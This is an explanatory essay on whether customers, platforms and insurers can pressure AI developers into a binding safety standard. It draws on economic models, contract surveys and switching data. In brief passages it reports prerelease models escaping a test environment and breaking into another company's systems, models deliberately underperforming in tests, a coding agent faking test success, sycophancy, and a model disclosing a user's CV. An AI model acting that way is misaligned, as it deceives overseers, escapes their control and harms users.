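# Can deployers, platforms and insurers make one AI safety standard binding?

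## What would make a safety standard binding without a law?

An AI safety standard is a set of requirements for an AI model, a product that runs on the model, or the company that trains it, written so that someone can check compliance. Most are voluntary. Two of the best known are the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US government's standards institute, and ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. Laws cover only some of the same issues. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, notes that the European Union has postponed some of the most demanding duties in its AI law until 2027 and 2028, while the United States relies on existing laws, state rules and voluntary guidance.

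A standard can be voluntary in law and still leave companies little choice. Any shop that takes card payments has to follow PCI DSS, the payment card brands' data-security standard. *PCI DSS and card brands* describes it as a private regulatory system that companies must join to function in the modern economy. In the United States, fire insurance underwriters founded the main body that drafts fire codes in 1896, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. The codes have no legal force until state and local governments adopt them, but governments almost always do, because insurers back the codes through their grading and pricing. For AI, *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2026) argues that voluntary standards from an open process are the most promising "second-best" form of governance where the ideal one is out of reach.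 Whether such a standard could bind a developer that dislikes it depends on the companies between the developer and the public.

### The chain from developer to public

In its simplest form the chain looks like this:

developer → cloud provider → deployer → user → people affected

*AI Supply Chains* (2025) gives the example of a hiring tool built from several components: one turns scanned documents into characters, the next extracts the text, and another predicts the quality of the candidate. Suppose a chain of shops recruits staff online with such a tool, and the component that judges candidates is a general-purpose model. A developer trained the model, a cloud provider lists it in a catalogue and rents out the computers it runs on, and a software firm built it into the hiring product. The shops' personnel office uses the product, and an applicant receives a rejection. Reed, Austria and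 colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, call the applicant the recipient, meaning someone who experiences the AI's action and had no part in producing it.

The software firm and the shops are both deployers, organisations that use a model in their own work or build it into a product. (*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act uses "deployer" only for the organisation that uses the system.) Insurers, app stores and payment networks are outside the chain but provide services to firms in it. An insurer may cover the software firm against a lawsuit from the applicant, an app store decides whether the hiring app reaches people's phones, and a payment network handles the subscription fees.

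Real AI supply chains are messier. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) extracted relationships between organisations from more than 13,000 public documents. One path in their data runs from OpenAI to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, through a Microsoft cloud licence. Amazon appears as a cloud provider, a trainer of models and an investor in the developer Anthropic, so a cloud provider that refuses to serve a developer may be refusing a company it has invested in.

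In the same data, the best-connected tenth of companies account for about 80 per cent of the relationships between companies. That figure counts relationships, not money, and it is biased towards large model providers because the search started from 36 of them. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites more than 18,000 organisations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service alone by late 2023. Pressure on a developer therefore has to pass from many customers, most of them small, to a few large suppliers.

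### What a standard can govern, and what a customer can see

A model's outputs are the most visible thing a standard can govern. The standard might require the model to refuse help with a chemical weapon, or to score equally qualified applicants alike. The shops can check a fair amount of this themselves. For example, they can feed the tool a few hundred invented CVs, change only the names, and compare the scores, though the results hold only for the inputs they tried. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) expect outputs to become a poorer guide over time, partly because future systems will combine several interacting models and partly because a capable model may deliberately underperform in a test.

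A standard can also govern how a deployed product behaves. This matters most for an agent, a system that receives a goal and chooses its own steps towards it. Typical requirements would cover the agent's permissions, its logs, and when a human must approve an action. The deployer has the logs and knows the setting, but knows little about the components it bought. Reed and colleagues give three reasons for this. Suppliers keep what they know about risks to themselves, most likely for commercial confidentiality. They may also not know that they have created a risk. And some risks arise only when components from different suppliers interact.

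More than one company makes the product. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) treats fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on specialised data, as joint production, in which the developer supplies the model and computing power and the downstream firm supplies data and expertise. Fine-tuning can unintentionally damage safeguards. Williams and colleagues cite research in which training on harmless, commonly used datasets weakened a model's safety behaviour. A model that met a standard when the developer released it may therefore fail that standard after it is fine-tuned for the hiring tool.

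Customers can observe almost nothing of how a developer trains its models, guards them against theft, or uses them internally before release or without any release. In July 2026, prerelease OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Cen and colleagues found 35 documents from 18 publishers about the event. The public learned of it afterwards, but customers could not have learned how OpenAI ran that evaluation by testing its commercial products. Brundage and colleagues note that developers might deploy certain dangerous systems only internally. They wrote in January 2026 that "no mechanism exists" to confirm with confidence that AI companies' safety claims are accurate. So the requirements that customers can check most easily are probably not the ones that bear on the largest risks.

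### Four tests of "binding"

A standard is binding in practice if developers follow it even when they would rather not, because ignoring it would leave them worse off. This definition breaks down into four tests, and the card-security standard is a useful comparison for each.

*A binding standard reaches unwilling developers.* A pledge that only careful companies sign fails this test, however well it is written. Developers can be unwilling for ordinary commercial reasons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that one developer's carelessness could devastate the whole industry, leaving its competitors to bear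 most of the cost. Card security standards apply to every business that handles card data, whether or not it is willing. AI customers have no similar influence over a developer that sells almost nothing. Brundage and colleagues name Safe Superintelligence Inc. as a company that does not prioritise external deployment.

Someone has to check compliance, because otherwise a careless developer can make the same safety claims as a careful one at lower expense. The checker needs access to the relevant facts and a reason to report them honestly. The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises recent US state proposals because developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them, which gives certifiers a financial motive to be lenient. Access is the harder problem when checking a developer's internal conduct. Brundage and colleagues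 define four levels of audit and say that current practice reaches only the lowest. An auditor at the highest level could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible.

*A breach has consequences.* One body can write a standard and another can punish breaches of it. The PCI Security Standards Council (2012), in *What are the consequences to my business if I do not comply*, states that it imposes no consequences itself, but that individual card brands may impose financial or operational ones. In a companion answer, the Council adds that each brand decides which companies must comply. The brands have this power because merchants need their networks. An AI standard with no counterpart to the card brands would fail this test, even if its author were competent, because a developer could lose its certificate without losing customers.

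*A binding standard has no easy way around it.* If one cloud catalogue drops an AI developer, the developer can sell through another or directly to customers. A software firm can buy a compliant model and then remove its safeguards by fine-tuning. A company can also comply in form only, by agreeing with its auditor on a scope too narrow to cover the serious risks. Merchants who want to accept payment cards have far fewer ways to avoid the card networks' rules.

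### Why it has to be one standard

A standard could do well on all four tests with some customers and still have little effect if other customers ask for a different one. Legislators in several US states already point companies to more than one voluntary framework, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Incentives or Obligations?* names both the NIST framework and ISO 42001 as examples. Suppose half of a developer's customers insist on standard A and the other half on standard B. If the two overlap heavily, the developer can meet both with much the same work, and the division does little harm. If they conflict, or if each requires costly separate work, the developer weighs the cost of each standard against the loss of only half its customers, and may end up meeting neither.

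The outcome is worse if customers accept any recognised certificate, because the developer then picks the cheapest and the strict standards lose their force. CEPA describes ISO 42001 as a candidate for the first global trust mark in AI, but reports that scepticism about private certification remains. Agreement on a single mark would stop developers from choosing between standards, but would not by itself make the mark demanding. ISO 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI and leaves open how strictly anyone tests a particular model.

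### Three kinds of pressure

Downstream actors can push a developer towards a standard in three ways. Deployers can refuse to buy, or they can write the standard into their contracts and leave if the developer breaks it. The shops in the example would do this indirectly, by telling the software firm that they will not renew while the tool runs on a non-compliant model.

Intermediaries such as app stores, cloud catalogues and payment networks can set conditions of access even if they do not use the model themselves. Their power comes from the customers who reach the developer through them. Access to those customers was at stake between Apple and xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok.

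Besides spreading losses, insurers monitor policyholders, identify cost-effective precautions and enforce private safety standards, according to a post from the Institute for Law and AI. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents with ties to insurance, is an attempt to build on this. An insurer can charge a software firm more if its model lacks an audit, or exclude AI losses from the policy altogether. The developer often feels this only indirectly, when deployers start to prefer the model that is cheaper to insure. Brundage and colleagues think insurance is most plausible for operational risks from the use of AI, and less so for the fundamentally uncertain risks of frontier development.

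*AI Governance through Markets* (2025) lists insurance, auditing, procurement and due diligence as market mechanisms. Auditing supplies information that buyers, platforms and insurers can act on but, unlike the other three, exerts no pressure of its own.

### The compliance condition

All this comes down to a comparison that a profit-seeking developer would make. Number its customers from 1 to n. Let mᵢ be the profit the developer expects from customer i, and let pᵢ be the probability that customer i really stops dealing with it if it does not comply. Let C be the cost of compliance, which includes testing, delay and sales lost to less careful rivals. The developer complies when

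p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + … + pₙmₙ > C, or in short Σ pᵢmᵢ > C.

The left side is the profit the developer expects to lose from refusals. Expected losses can be added even if customers tend to leave together, so the sum is correct.

The probability p combines the chance that the customer learns of a breach with the chance that it then acts. Customers have almost no chance of learning about a developer's internal conduct unless an auditor has inside access, so without one even a very determined customer adds almost nothing to the sum. The profit m should count only what the developer would really lose, so a buyer that leaves one cloud catalogue and buys the same model elsewhere hardly counts. An app store or cloud provider counts as a single party with a large m, because its m includes all the profit that passes through it and has no other route. The cost of compliance, C, depends on what the standard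 demands. A standard weak enough to cost developers almost nothing would meet the condition, so a standard can bind every developer without protecting anyone.

The probabilities also depend on one another. The economic historian Avner Greif's chapter *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State* examines a similar problem among medieval merchants: what stopped a ruler from seizing foreign traders' goods. Once trade had grown, a single trader's threat to stay away was not enough, because his future taxes were worth less to the ruler than the goods the ruler could take. A collective refusal to trade could work. Around 1050 the ruler of Sicily charged a group of Jewish traders a tariff of 10 per cent, although Islamic law specified 5 per cent. They sent their goods to Tunisia instead, and after a year he removed the extra charge.

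Such an embargo tends to undermine itself, though, because as trade shrinks, each remaining trader becomes more valuable to the ruler, who can then credibly promise good treatment to anyone who breaks it. Greif concludes that merchants often needed a guild with the power to coordinate an embargo and punish members who broke it. Von der Fehr and Harbord (2018), in *On the Enforcement of Trade Embargoes by the Merchant Guilds*, offer a different solution. In their model, demanding that the ruler compensate the injured merchants makes it worthwhile for each merchant to keep to the embargo.

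A developer under a partial boycott could likewise offer discounts to the customers who stay, which would lower p for them. Deployers of AI also have a weaker motive to boycott than the traders in Sicily, who were paying the tariff themselves. When a model harms a rejected applicant, or a company that has no contract with the developer, the customer whose boycott would put pressure on the developer has often lost nothing.

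## Do deployers' purchases push developers toward safer models?

A deployer can influence a developer through what it is willing to pay, without threatening to leave. Suppose a travel agency uses an AI chatbot to answer customers, and the chatbot gives them wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency loses money and reputation, so it will want to pay less for the model behind the chatbot, or more for a safer one. If enough deployers think this way, developers have a commercial reason to improve safety before anyone writes a standard.

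*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses the travel agency as an example to work out how strong this reason is. The strength depends mostly on who pays for accidents and who keeps the gain from preventing them.

### How accident costs reach the developer

Tsoy's main model has one developer and several competing deployers. The deployers bear the whole cost of accidents, on the reasoning that a developer does not fully control how they adapt and use its model. Events happen in this order:

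1. The developer chooses its safety investment n, the number of examples it collects for safety training.
2. The developer bargains with each deployer separately over the fee for access to the model.
3. Each deployer chooses its own additional investment k, also a number of training examples.
4. The deployers compete for customers by deciding how much to produce.

Everyone knows the earlier decisions and anticipates the later ones. For each unit that a deployer produces, its cost is

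c = a + b/(n_eff)^β, with n_eff = k + (n + 1)^ρ.

Here a is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model, b is the size of the penalty for imperfect training, and β sets how quickly more training reduces that penalty. The effective amount of safety training, n_eff, combines the developer's and the deployer's work. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the developer's general examples fit a deployer's task less well than the deployer's own.

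If b = 1 and β = 0.5, the safety part of the cost is 1/√100 = 0.10 when n_eff is 100. Raising n_eff to 400 cuts it to 0.05, and halving it again requires raising n_eff to 1,600. Each improvement costs more than the one before, so at some point the deployer stops raising n_eff.

The exponent ρ affects whether the developer or the deployers should supply the examples. If ρ = 0.5, the developer needs about 10,000 examples to bring n_eff to 100, while a deployer needs only about 100 of its own. But the developer's examples help every deployer, so if examples cost both parties the same, the developer is the cheaper source once it serves more than 100 deployers.

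In step 3, each deployer has a target for n_eff, the level at which one more example costs as much as it saves, and adds whatever the developer hasn't supplied. If the target is 100, the deployer adds 60 when the developer supplies 40 and 30 when the developer supplies 70, so the product is equally safe in both cases. The developer's work makes the product safer only if it supplies more than the target. The target also rises slowly with the penalty. With β = 0.5, accidents have to become eight times as expensive before deployers aim for four times as much training.

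### Who invests too much, and who too little

Competing deployers invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. When one travel agency cuts its accident costs, it can take customers from the others. The agency gains, but much of that gain is only a transfer within the industry. For ten deployers, with β = 0.5 and products halfway between unrelated and identical, Tsoy's formulas give a deployers' target about two and a half times the level that maximises industry profit.

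That does not mean the public gets too much safety, because neither industry profit nor Tsoy's main measure of welfare counts the direct harm that accidents do to consumers. More competition does not always help either, because it also reduces deployers' profits and therefore the amount worth investing.

The developer, by contrast, bears the full cost of its safety training but recovers only part of the benefit through fees. Suppose another round of training would cost the developer 60 and save each of two deployers 50. The training would be worth doing because it would save 100 in total. But if bargaining splits the savings evenly, the developer can raise its fees by only 50 in total, so it does not invest. The two deployers would be better off jointly paying the missing 10, but each bargains alone, and only after the developer has decided. Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem.

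A developer that charges by the token, the small unit of text in which usage is measured, invests less in safety than one that charges its running costs plus a flat subscription. A higher price per token raises the deployer's cost on every sale and makes the deployer less competitive, so it loses more than the developer gains. The developer therefore captures less of the value of a safer model.

One of Tsoy's results counts especially against the hope that deployers' concerns about accidents will influence developers. As long as deployers do some safety training themselves, the developer's investment depends on the price of training data and not on b, the penalty for accidents. This is because an extra example from the developer only saves deployers the cost of collecting their own. If the penalty rises, deployers do more safety training and the developer does the same amount as before. The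 penalty affects the developer only when it already does all the safety work. That is probably close to the truth for common faults such as toxic language, where one fix serves thousands of customers, and less so for specialised uses.

The results cover only everyday errors that become predictably rarer with more training data. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. He also assumes that the deployers are alike, that access to the model does not let one of them drive out the rest, and that additional safety training never makes the model less useful. Perhaps the most important assumption for buyers is that deployers know how much the developer has invested when they bargain over the fee. A deployer that cannot tell a carefully trained model from a carelessly trained one has no reason to pay more for the first.

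### Would more developers help?

Tsoy sketches an extension with several developers in an appendix. Before the game begins, each deployer is paired with a developer, in the simplest version at random. If their negotiations fail, the deployer can turn to another developer instead of doing without AI. This strengthens its bargaining position and lowers the fee. It does not change how much anyone invests in safety, because the better alternative affects how the two sides divide the gains but not the return on another training example. The extension also needs some cost of switching between models, since otherwise developers would undercut one another until none made a profit.

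In this sketch, competition among developers makes models cheaper but not safer. But the sketch is too simple to settle the question. Because it pairs customers with developers at random, customers can't reward safety in the most obvious way, by choosing the safer developer. It also seems to leave out an effect from the main model, where a developer's return on safety training grows with the number of deployers it serves. If several developers split the same deployers, each should have less reason to invest in that training.

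Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, also lower fees by giving deployers a better alternative. In Tsoy's model, a deployer that actually uses an open-weight model generally has a less safe product, because it relies only on that model's baseline safety and its own training.

### When a weak standard makes products less safe

In Tsoy's model, setting a minimum safety level for the finished product and enforcing it against deployers never reduces investment in safety. The minimum has no effect if it is below the deployers' own target. If it is higher, deployers train more and the developer never does less, although a very strict minimum could persuade deployers to give up AI.

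Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, reach a different conclusion. In the simplest version of their model, a developer brings a product to some level of safety and a deployer raises it further. The two have agreed in advance how to share the revenue, which is proportional to the product's final safety. Each pays a cost equal to the square of the safety it adds.

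If revenue equals the product's final safety and the developer and deployer split it evenly, the developer earns 0.5 for each unit of safety it adds. It stops at 0.25, where adding more would cost it more than it earns. The deployer then adds another 0.25 for the same reason, bringing the product's safety to 0.50.

Suppose a rule requires only the deployer to deliver safety of at least 0.49. If the developer contributes nothing, the deployer has to supply the full 0.49. This costs it 0.49² = 0.240, just less than its 0.245 share of the revenue, so it stays in business. The developer keeps the other 0.245 as profit, up from 0.188 before the rule. The product meets the requirement but is less safe than it would have been without the rule.

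The same equations, with the even split held fixed, give these outcomes for other minimum levels:

| Minimum for the deployer | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.372 | 0 |
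| 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 1.00, and 0.50 for the developer | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A very low safety minimum has no effect, because the developer earns more by contributing as usual. If the minimum is between 0.375 and 0.50, the developer contributes nothing, and safety falls by up to a quarter. A minimum above 0.50 makes the product safer, though at 0.80 the developer still contributes less than it would with no rule. At 1.00 it contributes more than it would with no rule, because the deployer would otherwise abandon the product.

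Laufer and colleagues prove that for any revenue split that gives both parties a share, some weak minimum backfires. How much the developer cuts its contribution depends on the bargaining. In their example with a minimum of 0.49, the parties can agree on a new split after learning of the rule. The developer then takes about 88 per cent of the revenue and cuts its contribution only slightly, from 0.25 to 0.245. Final safety is nevertheless 0.49.

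When both parties face a requirement (the last row of the table), safety doubles and both earn more than they would with no rule. Without a rule, each stops working on safety early because half the benefit of its work goes to the other, and neither can trust the other's promise to do more. Requirements on both sides make those promises credible, which is why Laufer and colleagues describe regulation as a commitment device and suggest that companies might even ask for it.

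### Why the two models disagree

According to Tsoy, the backfiring occurs because the other model assumes stylised quadratic costs and does not directly represent downstream competition and bargaining. Comparing the two games suggests that two features explain most of the difference in their results.

One difference between the models is how deployers respond when a developer does less. In the game of Laufer and colleagues, a deployer with no rule to meet adds 0.25 to safety regardless of what the developer supplies, so a developer that cuts its effort gets a less safe product and less revenue. A minimum safety level removes that penalty because the deployer must then make up the shortfall. In Tsoy's model, deployers already make up the shortfall until they reach their own target, so a weak minimum gives the developer no new opportunity to cut its effort.

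The developer's incentive also depends on when the price is agreed. Laufer and colleagues assume the parties agree on their shares before the developer invests, so the developer bears none of the cost of the extra work it leaves to the deployer. Tsoy assumes they agree on the fee afterwards. A deployer that has to do a lot of safety training itself will then pay less for the model, so the developer bears part of the cost of the safety work it neglected.

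Real purchases happen in both orders. A deployer choosing among models already on the market can test them before agreeing to a price, as in Tsoy's game. A deployer whose developer replaces the model halfway through a long contract is closer to the position that Laufer and colleagues describe. Neither analysis uses data from actual contracts, so they show what could happen but give little evidence of how often it does.

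Laufer has since made the policy argument for a general audience in *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East). He imagines a food safety law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no requirements on their suppliers. The suppliers can then relax their own checks because they know the restaurants will do the inspecting.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) advises policymakers to identify a harm as precisely as possible, then find the actor best placed to prevent it. Laufer thinks it is a mistake to look for one best-placed actor, because a duty on one company changes what the others do.

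His claim that duties on deployers alone let developers do less holds over a fairly wide range in his own model but never in Tsoy's. The stronger claim, that products become less safe, holds only if the duty is weak, meaning that it sets a minimum at or below what companies would have achieved anyway. Voluntary standards are particularly at risk of being this weak. If an industry designs a safety mark for finished AI products so that most of them already qualify, deployers have to do little to earn it, and developers may use it as an excuse to do less. A standard with separate requirements for the underlying model would avoid this problem.

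### Customers punish the faults they notice

Anthropic has popularised a more optimistic view of competition, which it calls a "race to the top". In this view, one developer shows that a safe model can sell, customers come to expect the same safety from other developers, and those developers have to provide it.

Deployers' purchases do push developers toward safer models to some extent. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, made it flatter its users and agree with almost anything. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) quotes chief executive Sam Altman admitting that the model had become "too sycophantic and annoying". Altman promised fixes, some of them on the same day. Users could see the fault, it irritated them, and they could switch to other chatbots.

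Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, argued that month against relying on a race to the top, and for minimum safety practices that would "lift up the floor". A race can make developers safer on average without making all of them safe enough, which matters if a single careless developer could cause a catastrophe. A race can also be slow. Anthropic often cites its safety framework as evidence that such a race can work, but Meta published one 17 months later.

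Customers may also struggle to tell whether a developer has fixed a fault, even a visible one. In May 2025 Adler tested ChatGPT for sycophancy and called the results "extremely weird", but an ordinary business customer is unlikely to run such tests. Users may never complain about faults they don't see, such as poor protection against theft of the model.

A defender of the race to the top can reply that models are often unreliable and unsafe for the same reason. A coding agent that fakes a successful test annoys the customer who wanted working code. The same tendency to satisfy the letter of an instruction by cheating would be dangerous in an agent with access to a power grid. If customers complain and the developer trains the agent to stop cheating, that training may reduce both problems. Tsoy's own list of faults supports this reply, because developers use similar training methods to reduce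 toxic language, stop a model giving unqualified advice and make it refuse to assist with misconduct.

How much this helps depends on whether fixing one fault also helps fix another. In an extension, Tsoy considers a model with several separate safety properties, each with its own training data and accident costs, where the parties decide on each property individually. In that case, if a fault costs deployers nothing, neither they nor the developer invest in correcting it, however much they spend on the rest. The reply therefore works only where the same training improves several properties together.

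This reply seems most plausible for faults in which a model ignores what its user wants, and much less plausible for misuse. A model that helps someone plan a crime is doing what its user asked, and the victims are not the developer's customers. Some customers will prefer a model that refuses less. The reply also depends on the developer fixing the cause. The developer could instead train the model to avoid the specific behaviour that customers complained about, and leave the underlying tendency in place.

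### What business customers ask of their suppliers

Most of the available evidence from contracts suggests that deployers are not pushing hard for safer models. The law firm Bennett Jones reports in *The Hidden Hazards of Vendor AI Terms and Conditions* that AI vendors typically disclaim responsibility for data breaches, regulatory breaches and discriminatory outputs, leaving the customer to absorb the legal and reputational damage.

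Stanford Law School's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* cites a finding by TermScout, a company that analyses contracts, that 88 per cent of AI vendors cap their own liability, compared with 81 per cent across online software generally. Only 38 per cent cap the customer's liability, compared with 44 per cent. The gap is wider for promises about the product itself. According to Law Journal Newsletters (2025), just 17 per cent of the AI contracts that TermScout studied warrant even that the product matches its documentation, compared with 42 per cent for online software. These figures cover AI vendors in general, many of which presumably build on other companies' models.

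These terms fit Tsoy's assumption that accident costs fall on deployers. In his model, dividing existing liability differently between developer and deployers does not change safety investment, because a developer that takes on more liability charges a higher fee. But this result depends on both sides knowing how safe the model is. When the customer cannot check, a developer's willingness to accept liability is one of the few signs that it trusts its product, and most vendors do not give that sign.

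Some of the largest buyers are asking for more protection in their contracts. Morgan Lewis' *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* reports that sophisticated customers now push for performance warranties, audit rights and liability tied to results. Vendors resist some of these terms, but the law firm sees the balance slowly shifting toward customers in at least some deals. Part of the resistance has a technical basis. The National Law Review explains that AI models are opaque and their outputs unpredictable, which makes it hard to address a specific concern in a contract. Conventional software vendors can much more easily trace an output back to its code and data.

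Many customers never get as far as negotiating, because they do not know what they are buying. Ncontracts, which sells vendor-risk services, surveyed 173 people in financial services between November 2025 and January 2026. MBA NewsLink's *Ncontracts* reports that 72 per cent were only partially aware of which of their vendors used AI, and that no organisation felt extremely confident about managing the risk. Banks and insurers have long experience of supervising suppliers, so other industries are unlikely to do much better.

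Cleary Gottlieb's *Managing AI Risk* (2026) notes that many companies vet AI suppliers under their traditional vendor policies, although AI tools call for tailored checks and audits. After a workshop with vendors and procurement staff in March 2026, the British industry body techUK reported that questions about liability, transparency and model drift (changes in a model's behaviour over time) were going unanswered in conversations with vendors.

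State of AI's *Enterprise AI Due Diligence* summarises a September 2025 survey of 136 organisations. Of these, 15 per cent had AI clauses in their vendor codes of conduct, and 14 per cent had audited at least half of their vendors. The summary is anonymous and second-hand, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. It also reports that a widely used vendor questionnaire now maps to ISO 42001, which suggests that buyers are starting to ask more uniform questions, even if few check the answers.

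Business customers often reconsider their AI vendors. In a survey of 150 enterprise decision-makers that the investment firm Madrona released in August 2026, 77 per cent re-evaluated their vendors at least every six months or on a rolling basis. Subscription Insider's *Survey* (2026) notes that this figure does not show how many reviews lead to a switch. In another survey, reported by Supply Chain Dive, nearly half of enterprise buyers had switched software providers to get better AI features, and more than two-thirds would pay extra for AI capabilities if vendors could show value or productivity gains. None of these figures shows how many customers left a supplier because its model was unsafe.

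## Can a deployer threaten to leave when models are not interchangeable?

A threat to leave puts pressure on a developer only if the deployer could realistically carry it out. The software firm whose hiring tool runs on a general-purpose model might stay with a developer that refuses to meet a safety standard, either because no other model judges applications as well or because switching to an equally good one would take a lot of money and time.

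### Why models are hard to swap

A single ranking of models can hide differences in how well they do particular tasks. Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, at first built its product entirely on OpenAI's models. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (Costa, 2026) recounts that in 2025 the company tested other models on legal work and found no single best one. Google's Gemini was strongest at drafting and OpenAI's o3 at pre-trial analysis. A law firm that mostly drafts contracts would therefore lose drafting quality by leaving Google, even for a model with a higher average score.

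Switching models takes work even when the two are equally good. The software firm has probably spent months adjusting its prompts, the instructions it sends to the model with each application. A prompt that makes one model spread its scores from 1 to 10 might make another give almost everyone a 7, so the firm would have to rewrite its prompts and test them again. If it fine-tuned the model on the developer's servers, it would have to leave that version behind.

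Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, adds two obstacles to switching models. Stored conversations do not transfer easily between providers, and companies have to set up again the permissions that let an AI agent use their other software. Shared protocols for connecting tools remove part of this work. Each new supplier also needs approval, which according to Costa means a separate security review, model documentation in a different format, and another agreement on how the supplier stores and uses data. Staff also have to change their habits, since programmers who know what one model tends to get wrong must learn this again for the next.

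Most of these costs are one-time, and a deployer can reduce them in advance by keeping prompts and tests that work with several models. If the replacement model is worse, however, the deployer can do little about it and loses out every month until another developer catches up. At the frontier, that may not take long. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models on several tests. Anthropic overtook it within days with Claude Opus 5.

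A deployer that leaves a provider over safety also needs a replacement that meets the standard. Kimi K3 might attract a customer who wants a lower bill, but Taboga notes that its developer, Moonshot, acknowledged the model can make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when a request is ambiguous. An earlier version disclosed a user's CV to an unrelated person. A deployer leaving over safety may therefore have fewer alternatives than one leaving over price.

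### The compliance condition in numbers

The first section compared the cost of compliance with the profit a developer expects to lose from refusals. Suppose complying with a standard would cost a developer $8 million, and a group of buyers who want the standard brings the developer $20 million in profit over the same period.

If the buyers can switch easily and have a 90 per cent chance of leaving, the developer expects to lose 0.9 × $20 million = $18 million by refusing, so it complies at a cost of $8 million. If switching is hard and the chance is only 25 per cent, the expected loss is $5 million, so the developer refuses. The expected loss equals the cost of complying when the chance of leaving is 40 per cent.

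The buyers also have to learn of the breach. Suppose they would leave with 90 per cent probability if they knew, but have only a 50 per cent chance of finding out. The developer expects to lose 0.5 × 0.9 × $20 million = $9 million, barely enough to make it comply. If the buyers' chance of finding out is one in three, the expected loss drops to $6 million and the developer refuses to comply.

Each buyer compares its own cost of staying with a non-compliant developer to its cost of leaving. Suppose that over three years, staying would cost one buyer $900,000 in accidents and legal trouble. Moving would cost $500,000 once, and the replacement model would be worth $200,000 less to the buyer each year, or $600,000 in total. If the buyer faced only one of these costs, it would leave, because each is less than $900,000. Together they come to $1.1 million, so it stays.

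### How often customers change developers

The most widely repeated figures on switching come from Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm. It surveyed 150 technical decision-makers at companies building AI applications, from 30 June to 10 July 2025. In the previous year, 11 per cent had switched vendors, 66 per cent had upgraded to a newer model from the same vendor, and 23 per cent had not changed models. Costa repeats the first two figures but credits them to a later Menlo report with a sample of about 500, which makes them look more reliable than they are.

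Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which the same report names as the new market leader, and loyal customers make that investment look better. The figures also measure how often customers left, not how often they could have. Menlo describes switching as relatively easy, and a customer that stays because it is content might still leave after a serious breach.

Teams can change models quickly when they stay with the same developer. Within a month of Claude 4's release, 45 per cent of Anthropic's users in the survey were using Claude 4 Sonnet. They still had to check their prompts, but their contracts and security approvals presumably stayed in place. This suggests that the burden of taking on a new supplier may deter customers from switching developers at least as much as the work of adjusting to a new model.

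A year earlier, Menlo had surveyed companies about why they moved to a new model. In the passage Willison (2024) quotes, 46 per cent named security and safety, slightly ahead of price at 44 per cent and performance at 42 per cent. This is some of the best evidence that safety affects purchases at all. But the answer combines safety with security, and many respondents were probably thinking of their own company's data.

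Usage data don't depend on what people tell a survey. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, a service that offers hundreds of models through one connection. Most of the analysis covers November 2024 to November 2025. Across models, a 10 per cent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more usage. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about 13 times as much per token as Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, yet had about one and a half times the usage.

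Better models usually cost more, so a comparison across models mixes the effect of price with the effect of quality. It does not show how many users would leave if one developer raised its price, or dropped a safety standard, and changed nothing else. We therefore cannot conclude from it that customers hardly react to price or that developers have little to fear.

The same data show that some users stay much longer than others. About 40 per cent of those who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, were still active five months later, well above the share for people who started later. Aubakirova and colleagues think these early users had found the first model that solved their problem and had built their systems around it. The researchers saw little friction among open-weight models, and MiniMax went from no traffic to substantial traffic in a single quarter.

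OpenRouter's customers probably switch models more readily than most, because the service exists to make switching easy. The data leave out much of the use by large companies, which have more approvals to repeat when they switch. If users stay with expensive models even on OpenRouter, a bank with a slow procurement department is unlikely to switch more readily.

### Customers who moved for a lower price

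Taboga, of the Bank of Italy, studies two releases that suddenly gave customers a cheaper or equally good alternative. DeepSeek's R1 came close to OpenAI's best reasoning model in January 2025 at a small fraction of the price. Kimi K3 followed in July 2026, priced nearer to its American rivals. If customers could swap models freely, the release of Kimi K3 should have been bad news for every developer selling a similar model.

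Shares in Zhipu AI and MiniMax, two other Chinese developers, fell by 35 and 17 per cent, while futures linked to OpenAI and Anthropic fell by only 5.0 and 1.8 per cent. Taboga attributes the difference to American developers selling a whole service, with tools, computing capacity and contractual guarantees that a customer does not get by downloading another model. He acknowledges that the price movements are weak evidence. The futures may trade too thinly to be informative, and the movements coincided with company earnings, a wider fall in chip shares and news of war between the United States and Iran.

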